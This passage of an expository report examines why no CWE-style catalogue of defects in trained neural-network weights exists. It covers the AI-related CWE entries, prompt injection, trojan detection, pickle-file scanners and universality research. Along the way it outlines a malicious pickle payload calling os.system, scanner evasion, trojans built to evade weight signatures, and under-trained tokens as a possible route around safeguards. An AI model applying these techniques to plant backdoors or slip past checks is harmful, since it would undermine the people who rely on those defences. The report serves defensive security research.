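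NIST also maintains the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a public collection of programs with known weaknesses. The US National Security Agency created one of its best-known parts, Juliet, a suite of tens of thousands of small test cases in C, C++ and Java. Each case has one CWE number and contains a flawed version of some code and similar versions without the flaw, so a tester can measure misses and false alarms separately. If a tool warns about 70 of 100 flawed null-pointer examples and 10 of 100 correct ones, it has missed 30 per cent of the flaws and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct examples.

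Small artificial programs are easier to analyse than large real ones, so a tool that scores well on Juliet may not give useful results on real software. NIST's Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), which began in 2008, has also used real programs, including some with vulnerabilities already recorded in CVE. Toolmakers run their tools on the chosen programs, and NIST's researchers analyse the warnings. In the fifth exposition, the sound analyzer Frama-C found systematic mistakes in hundreds of Juliet's test cases.

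The closest equivalent for trojan detectors is the IARPA programme's collection of models labelled clean or trojaned.

### CWE's entries on machine learning

In April 2026, MITRE gathered the weaknesses that matter for machine learning into one view, which contained 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Thirteen of the 17 are general software faults that often appear in AI products, such as OS command injection (CWE-78) and missing authorisation. The other four are specific to AI. CWE has no field for whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it, so the last column below is inferred from the entries' definitions.

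| Entry | Added | Mistake | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | March 2018 | Failing to detect or handle inputs altered to cause wrong recognition | Model and surrounding software |
| CWE-1426 | July 2024 | Using a generative model's output without checking it adequately | Surrounding software |
| CWE-1427 | November 2024 | Building prompts in which the model confuses user input with the developer's instructions | Mainly surrounding software |
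| CWE-1434 | September 2025 | Running a generative model with settings that cause too many errors | Configuration |

CWE-1426 describes a weakness in programs that trust a model's output, and treats the model as a component that nobody can fully control. GCVE's *CWE 1426*, a copy of the entry, gives the example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT. The interface checked what users typed but did not properly sanitize what the model returned, so the output could carry a script into a web page.

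CWE-1427 covers prompt injection. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) records that it includes parts of two submissions from the previous year. MITRE places it under CWE-77, the same parent as CWE-78, because in both cases outside text becomes an instruction. But the usual remedy for CWE-78 works less well for prompts. A system command has a fixed grammar, so a programmer can list the characters that need neutralising. A malicious prompt can be plain English, and GCVE's *CWE 1427* explains that the model often has no way to tell it from a legitimate one. The model's limitation contributes to the weakness, though the entry defines the mistake by how the product constructs its prompts.

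Developers already use this entry to classify real faults. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, GitLab assigned CWE-1427 in October 2026 to a vulnerability that could let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions. The inserted text could produce commands that appeared to come from other users.

The "inference parameters" in the title of CWE-1434 are settings that the operator chooses when running the model, rather than weights. One example is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Changing the temperature can make a model's answers less reliable without altering its weights.

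Version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses to CWE, but MITRE's change report lists no change to the AI-specific group's membership. The new version does let entries record when a weakness arises in an AI system's life cycle, whose phases don't always match those of ordinary software development.

### The entry closest to the weights

CWE-1039, *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, is the only one of the four that places part of the fault inside the trained model. In CWE version 4.20, MITRE attributes the weakness to inadequate training data and testing, as well as to software that does not validate the model's inputs. One of the entry's examples is an autonomous vehicle misreading an altered road sign.

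Several of the suggested mitigations would change the weights, such as by pruning the less relevant ones or training on adversarial examples, but none of the entry's detection methods examines the weights. Those methods are watching for sudden drops in accuracy or unexpected outputs, checking that inputs resemble the training and test data, and comparing the predictions of several models. The first and third require running a model, and the second examines only its inputs.

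A trojan loosely fits the definition of CWE-1039, since its trigger makes the network recognise the wrong thing. But the entry also covers networks that nobody has tampered with, and the causes it gives don't include an attacker planting the fault during training. A developer who learned only that a network had CWE-1039 would not know whether to look for a poisoned dataset or a shortage of training examples.

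MITRE acknowledges that this part of CWE lacks detail. CWE-1039 is a class with no base-level weaknesses below it, and MITRE suggests in the entry's notes that this gap may reflect a lack of research on classifying such weaknesses. It advises anyone using the entry to look carefully for the original mistake first. For ordinary programs, CWE has more specific entries on planted faults, such as CWE-506 (embedded malicious code) and CWE-511 (logic or time bomb). A time bomb activates on a certain date or condition, much as a trojan activates on its trigger. Neither CWE-506 nor CWE-511 was in the April 2026 AI view.

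### Scanners that search the model file for code

Some tools inspect a model without running it and report findings that fit a CWE entry. For example, Protect AI's ModelScan and the open-source tool picklescan search a model's file for executable code. These findings fall under CWE-502, the deserialization of untrusted data. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file.

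Many developers have shared models in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. These instructions can import and call Python functions, so an attacker can add some like the following to a model file:

1. Fetch the function `system` from Python's `os` module.
2. Take the text of a command.
3. Call the function on that text.

The command runs when someone loads the file, before the network has processed any input. Picklescan reads the instructions without executing them and checks the functions they import against a list of dangerous ones. Here it would report `os.system`. ModelScan also handles other formats, including Keras files, in which a layer may contain arbitrary Python code.

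This is ordinary static analysis, with a recognisable bug pattern and a location for each finding. As with other pattern matchers, an attacker may evade it by using a dangerous function that is not on the list, or a file that the scanner reads differently from the program that loads it. In 2025 the security company JFrog reported three ways to get malicious files past picklescan.

The scanners treat the weights as data and do not judge what the network computes. Suppose someone plants a trojan by poisoning and saves the weights in safetensors, a format that holds arrays of numbers and a description of them. The file would pass the scan because it contains no malicious code, but the network would still misclassify the sign with the polygon. An ordinary network may also come in a file that deletes the user's documents, so a buyer has to check for each problem separately.

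### Lists of attacks

Most catalogues specific to machine learning classify something other than weaknesses. MITRE's own ATLAS, for example, classifies the behaviour of attackers. Its columns are tactics, meaning the attacker's immediate goals, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. Each column lists techniques for reaching that goal, and ATLAS illustrates them with case studies of real incidents and research exercises. It describes a trojan by the actions that create it, such as poisoning training data or manipulating a model.

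NIST's report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which they occur. Its main groups for predictive models are evasion, which alters inputs to a finished model; poisoning, which tampers with training; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its data. It lists trojans as backdoor poisoning attacks.

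Such lists help developers anticipate threats, but an attack category doesn't specify what an analyst should look for in the weights. One kind of attack can produce different traces, or none that a given method can detect. The outlier that Fields and colleagues found in image classifiers was missing from the code models of Hussain and colleagues, although the lists would class both attacks as backdoor poisoning.

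The same confusion between attacks and faults affects CWE. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* notes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses that make them possible, and that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities turn out to concern ordinary software faults.

### Lists of faults and failures

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova and colleagues (2020) used a method closer to the one MITRE used to build CWE. They examined 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners about problems they had encountered. They derived five main groups from these faults: the model's design, its inputs and the arrays that hold them, training, the use of graphics processors, and the use of programming interfaces. They also surveyed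 another 21 developers about 15 categories of fault, and at least half had experienced each of 13 categories.

The faults are mistakes that developers make before or during training, such as wrong labels in the training data, a poorly chosen learning rate or a mismatch between the sizes of two arrays. Some stop the program, while others let it finish and produce a poor network. Even then, the taxonomy describes the cause and not the resulting weights. A high value of α in WeightWatcher might suggest that a layer is badly trained, but it would not show whether the labels or the learning rate were to blame. The taxonomy also concerns honest mistakes, so it isn't designed to cover planted trojans.

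The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of particular models and systems. It classifies each failure as a matter of security, ethics or performance, and by the stage of development involved. A record might describe a language model that gives biased answers to a set of test prompts. AVID resembles CVE more than CWE, because its records describe individual cases. Someone who found a working trojan in a public model could report it to AVID with the trigger as evidence, without knowing which weights were responsible.

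Proposals for disclosing AI flaws follow the same approach. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside researchers and a way to pass reports to every developer affected. Standard reports would make failures easier to reproduce and compare. MITRE derived the first CWE types from a large collection of comparable reports, but its team could trace many of the vulnerabilities to mistakes in code. A report that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt usually doesn't identify an equivalent cause.

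No public catalogue appears to be organised by patterns in trained weights. The closest equivalents are lists inside individual detectors, such as DFBScanner's 62 indicators, but these are measurements rather than named defects. No entry explains the causes, consequences and remedies of an unusually large bias or a row of weights with a large norm.

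## Why has no catalogue of weight-level defects emerged?

Nobody appears to have argued in print for or against a CWE-style list of defects in weights. The nearest published dispute is over whether a flaw in a trained model should get a number in CVE, the list of individual vulnerabilities. Most explanations for the missing catalogue therefore combine a documented fact about networks with an inference that this fact hindered the catalogue's development.

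### Does a flaw in a model count as a vulnerability?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models in most cases. The company argues that CVE exists to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas any model may leak training data or misread altered images, and that recording this for one more model would not help its users. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault is in the application that passed the query on. Its one exception is deliberately planted trojans, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

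The CVE programme's AI working group takes a similar view, recorded in CVE Board minutes, that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also places poisoning outside the traditional scope of CVE, but the security company sees this as a reason to modernise how people share vulnerability information.

These arguments apply less well to CWE, which lists types of weakness rather than individual cases. MITRE notes that CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. In principle, then, CWE could include a defect in the weights. The obstacles are practical, and MITRE says research on such weaknesses is still at an early stage.

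### Weights without names

A bug pattern must be described in terms of parts that a checker can recognize. The null-pointer checker could search for a pointer that is dereferenced and then tested for null because every C program marks pointers and tests in the same way. A neural network's hidden units have no such labels, and their order is arbitrary. Superposition makes recognizing parts harder still because one unit can serve several features.

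For example, two hidden units can carry three features if each feature has its own direction:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit that takes input only from unit 1 receives 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. If it replaces negative numbers with zero, it responds to A alone. The network can therefore distinguish the three features as long as they seldom occur together. But unit 1 helps represent all three features and unit 2 helps represent two of them, so a rule about a large weight on either unit would not identify a single feature.

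Researchers have documented both facts about hidden units, but it is only an inference that these facts prevented a catalogue. The arbitrary order of the units is a weak explanation. Reese and colleagues describe a test in which analysts sorted the entries of each weight matrix by value before classifying the network, so that order no longer mattered. On networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign transformers. Sorting also discards useful information about position, and on one group of ResNets that had started from pretrained weights, AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

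Superposition is a more serious obstacle, but researchers have started to name parts of networks despite it. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one part of an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "there" that often come before "is". Most of the query and key parts in that layer span several attention heads, so a catalogue organised by head would have split them up.

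Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of parts available to the method, from half to four times the original number. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts every time. With transcoders, a rival method that imitates layers using a list of features, the number of features used grew roughly in step with the number allowed. This is some evidence that the parts belong to the network and don't just reflect the analyst's settings.

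### Would the names carry over to another network?

A catalogue needs names that apply to more than one network. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small language model designs from different random starts, most of them 50 times. They matched each attention head in one copy with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern was most similar on the same prompts. In one eight-layer design, the matches had an average similarity of 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper layers, the heads that failed to recur also tended to be more important to the model than other heads in their layer. Weight decay made heads considerably more consistent across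 copies, so universality depends partly on the training recipe.

Even when a mechanism recurs across models, it may be in a different layer in each. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, as they learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The copies' performance developed in much the same way, but their most important attention heads were in different layers. At a coarser scale, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that models trained from four random starts had very similar overall structures.

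Sparse autoencoders also reproduce coarse features more consistently than fine ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the lists from two training runs with different random starts. The share of features that appeared in both was 91.8 per cent for lists of 512 features, 87.0 per cent for 4,096 and 54.5 per cent for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93 per cent for a list of 15 features, though with a different model and matching rule.

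Short lists of broad features thus seem more repeatable than long lists of specific ones, but a useful description of a defect would probably have to be specific. These comparisons also keep the underlying model fixed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the features of two different models have no given correspondence, so researchers have to match them before comparing the models.

But defect patterns for code don't require programs to match in this much detail either. Few programs contain a variable called `tty`, but the null-pointer pattern applies to many programs because they all have pointers. Networks also share some kinds of parts. Many language models, including Bushnaq and colleagues' model, have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. A catalogue could refer to such parts, although researchers have named far fewer faulty arrangements of them than programmers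 have of pointers.

### Signatures that depend on other networks

Most signatures of trojans are statistical and only have meaning in comparison with a population of networks or a reference model. They also change with the architecture, the size of the network and the training recipe. Reese and colleagues say directly that weight analysis needs tailoring to each domain or architecture. One linear classifier of weights in the IARPA programme had the following results:

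| Task of the networks | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.99 |
| Question answering | 0.97 |
| Object detection, earlier round | 0.96 |
| Object detection, later round | 0.52 |

The classifier was nearly perfect in the earlier object-detection round but no better than chance in the later one. Another detector reached 0.93 in the later round, so the trojans there were detectable.

The claim that this variation prevented a catalogue is an inference, and the history of code analysis gives good reason to doubt it. Code patterns also depend on context. A null-pointer rule is useless in a language without null pointers, and MITRE uses variant entries for weaknesses tied to one language or technology. A catalogue of weight defects could likewise have one variant for each architecture or popular base model. Code analysis also uses statistics, as the ranking formula of Engler and colleagues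 shows.

Still, a programming language stays much the same for years, and you can usually tell from a source file which language it is in. For neural networks, Reese and colleagues found detectors extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which a file of weights need not include.

The other difference is whether a person can check the warning by inspection. When a statistical checker reports that a function takes a lock and never releases it, a programmer reads the function and decides whether the report is right. An analyst who receives a high trojan score can't verify it by reading the weight matrix.

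### Few reports from the field

MITRE built CWE from real vulnerabilities, whereas researchers made most of the known trojaned networks for tests. There are also far more public records of software vulnerabilities than of AI vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 327,000 CVE records, with an average of 174 new ones a day in 2026. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and these cover AI failures in general.

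Some lists include anticipated problems. *CORTEX* (2025) names more than 120 AI vulnerabilities but gives risk scores only to those with enough incident data. It includes many of the others because they seem likely to emerge or to become more important.

The existing reporting systems may also miss flaws in models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether CVE captures AI vulnerabilities adequately, and sorts the records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: adversarial attacks, the AI supply chain and vulnerabilities unrelated to AI. It is also often harder to decide what counts as a flaw in a model than in a program. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a model flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and proposes adjudication to decide which reports are valid, a step the null-pointer rule doesn't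 require.

No source attributes the missing catalogue to the shortage of reports, and two facts count against that explanation. Researchers have far more labelled specimens than the roughly 1,500 MITRE started with; Sun and colleagues alone collected 13,300 adapters. Land and Bartolo also searched public models for under-trained tokens and confirmed thousands without waiting for reports.

The labelled collections are less varied than their size suggests, because most of the specimens were made with a few recipes. For instance, all the trojaned adapters in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' collection used one of two triggers. By contrast, the vulnerabilities MITRE catalogued came from programmers who made their mistakes independently. Trojans planted by real attackers might be just as varied, but a trojan that works as intended goes unnoticed, so the lack of reports doesn't show how common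 they are.

### From a flagged weight to an explanation

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that weight analysis may flag a pattern without showing why. They also describe completely removing a trojan as an unsolved problem, since a defender can reduce the threat but can't be sure that nothing remains. Readers could learn little about consequences or repair from a catalogue entry for such a pattern.

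One test team used sparse autoencoders to look for a feature that represented a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". The team listed the features active in a trojaned question-answering model and in a clean one. If the trojan had its own feature, triggered and ordinary text should share fewer active features in the trojaned model. They did in several layers, but the same happened when the team compared kinds of harmless text, so the trojan could not explain the difference. The team could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature, but thought a method given more information about the trojan might succeed.

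Another experiment did roughly locate trojans in a language model. The team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise when a trojan was active. The best probe for each trojan had an AUC of 0.935 on average, and for almost all trojans performance levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. However, training the probes required inputs containing the trigger, which the buyer of a suspect model doesn't have.

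The best evidence that weights can explain a behaviour and permit a repair is an edit by Bushnaq and colleagues. They found a part of the model that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed only its output, raising the score of the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face. The edit worked without retraining.

A LoRA adapter trained by ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. An adapter trained on ten examples did better than the hand edit near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour that seemed to depend on a few parts with no other role.

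Other behaviours are more complicated, such as how the model predicts a closing angle bracket, which Bushnaq and colleagues also traced. A graph of 14 parts gave the right answer when the rest were removed, but it failed completely in a stricter test that switched the supposedly irrelevant parts partly back on in damaging combinations. Under the stricter test, they found a graph of 162 parts for a slightly shorter version of the prompt. Even that graph shows only how strongly the parts influence one another, not what they compute together.

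*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) makes such work less demanding by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This would suit an analyst who already has examples of the faulty behaviour. For a trojan, those examples would have to contain the trigger.

The lack of a repair may matter less than the lack of an explanation. A buyer who suspects an adapter can delete it and use another, much as people delete an infected file without correcting its code. But an analyst who can't say what the suspicious weights do can't easily show that the warning was right.

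### Attackers, time and demand

Reese and colleagues expect attackers to keep changing their methods as detectors improve, for instance by spreading a trojan over several layers. Published signatures might therefore quickly become less useful. Fields and colleagues were already able to train a network to evade their own signatures.

This explanation is too broad, because it would also imply that antivirus signatures don't work. Malware writers have altered their files to avoid known signatures for decades, but signatures remain useful because many old files stay in circulation. A list of digital fingerprints of known trojaned weight files would work in the same way, with practically no false alarms. It would also fit the exception that NVIDIA allows. But any further training changes the fingerprint, and the list would record individual cases, as CVE does, rather than types of defect. The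 explanation also doesn't apply to most of CWE, which concerns honest mistakes by programmers who aren't trying to evade detection.

Weight-level analysis is also young. Tran and colleagues published spectral signatures in 2018, and the IARPA programme began work in 2020. CWE appeared in 2006, 28 years after Lint, when companies were already paying for code analysis. Weight-level analysis probably has far fewer paying users than code analysis had then, though this is inferred without sales figures.

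The field's newness can't fully explain the lack of a catalogue, since MITRE published its entry on prompt injection only about five months after it was submitted. Prompt injection was also a new weakness, but developers could see the faulty prompts in their own code and clearly needed a shared name for it.

### Two trial entries

Filling in the main fields of a CWE entry gives a more direct test of these explanations. The first trial entry is for under-trained tokens:

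| Field | Proposed content | Can it be completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The vocabulary contains a token that was nearly absent from the model's training data, so its weights are barely trained | Yes |
| Place in the hierarchy | A base weakness | Partly; none of the four AI entries is a suitable parent |
| Introduction | When developers choose data for the tokenizer and the model | Yes |
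| Consequences | Garbled or invented text, and perhaps a way around safeguards | Yes |
| Detection methods | Rank tokens by their embeddings, then test the most suspicious with prompts | Yes, with different indicators for different designs |
| Mitigations | Match the tokenizer's data to the model's | Yes |
| Observed examples | "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, and thousands of tokens in other public models | Yes |

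The second is for a trojan installed by fine-tuning:

| Field | Proposed content | Can it be completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to a trigger with behaviour that its user doesn't expect | Only as behaviour, with no description of the weights |
| Place in the hierarchy | Possibly under CWE-506, embedded malicious code | Yes, though MITRE might prefer another parent |
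| Introduction | During fine-tuning, often through poisoned examples | Yes |
| Consequences | Whatever the attacker chose | Only in general terms until someone finds the trigger |
| Detection methods | Scores from ΔW, trigger inversion | Partly; the scores need a reference model and new thresholds for each base model |
| Mitigations | Check where data and models come from; discard suspect adapters | Prevention only, since no repair guarantees removal |
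| Observed examples | Models that researchers trojaned for tests | No stream of field cases |

Reliance on statistics and variation between networks make a catalogue harder to write and maintain, but they don't prevent it. The entry for under-trained tokens is nearly complete, even though its indicators are statistical and depend on the training recipe. This suggests that these obstacles aren't the main reasons no catalogue has emerged.

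The two entries also differ in other ways. Every token has a name, and its row in the embedding matrix has a known role, so an analyst can find it despite superposition in the hidden layers. The weights point to a known cause, which suggests a remedy. Public models contain plenty of examples, and no attacker is trying to hide them. With so many differences, an analyst can't tell from two entries which difference matters most.

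Nobody planted the bracket-counting fault that Gao and colleagues found, and it also occurs in ordinary models, so neither attackers nor a lack of real cases can be the obstacle to cataloguing it. A catalogue entry could describe the fault, its consequence and a test that runs the model. But nobody has a pattern that a tool could use to find it in an ordinary model's weights. Gao and colleagues needed a specially trained sparse model and task data to find the fault.

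Accidental faults in the middle of a network are thus hard to catalogue for the same reason as trojans. The main obstacle to a catalogue is therefore the lack of an established link between patterns in the weights and behaviours, probably because a network's parts have no shared names. Attackers make this problem worse for trojans. The shortage of field reports limits how many entries people could write and how well they could test them. This ranking is an inference from three cases, and a decomposition method that worked on large models could change it.

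None of this explains why CWE lacks an entry for under-trained tokens. Better explanations are that the field is young and demand is weak. Few people outside model development ever handle a tokenizer, and the developers who do can fix a bad token without a CWE number. Perhaps no one has submitted an entry. MITRE could also assign a number to fine-tuned trojans if it defined them by their behaviour, but an analyzer could not use that definition to search the weights.
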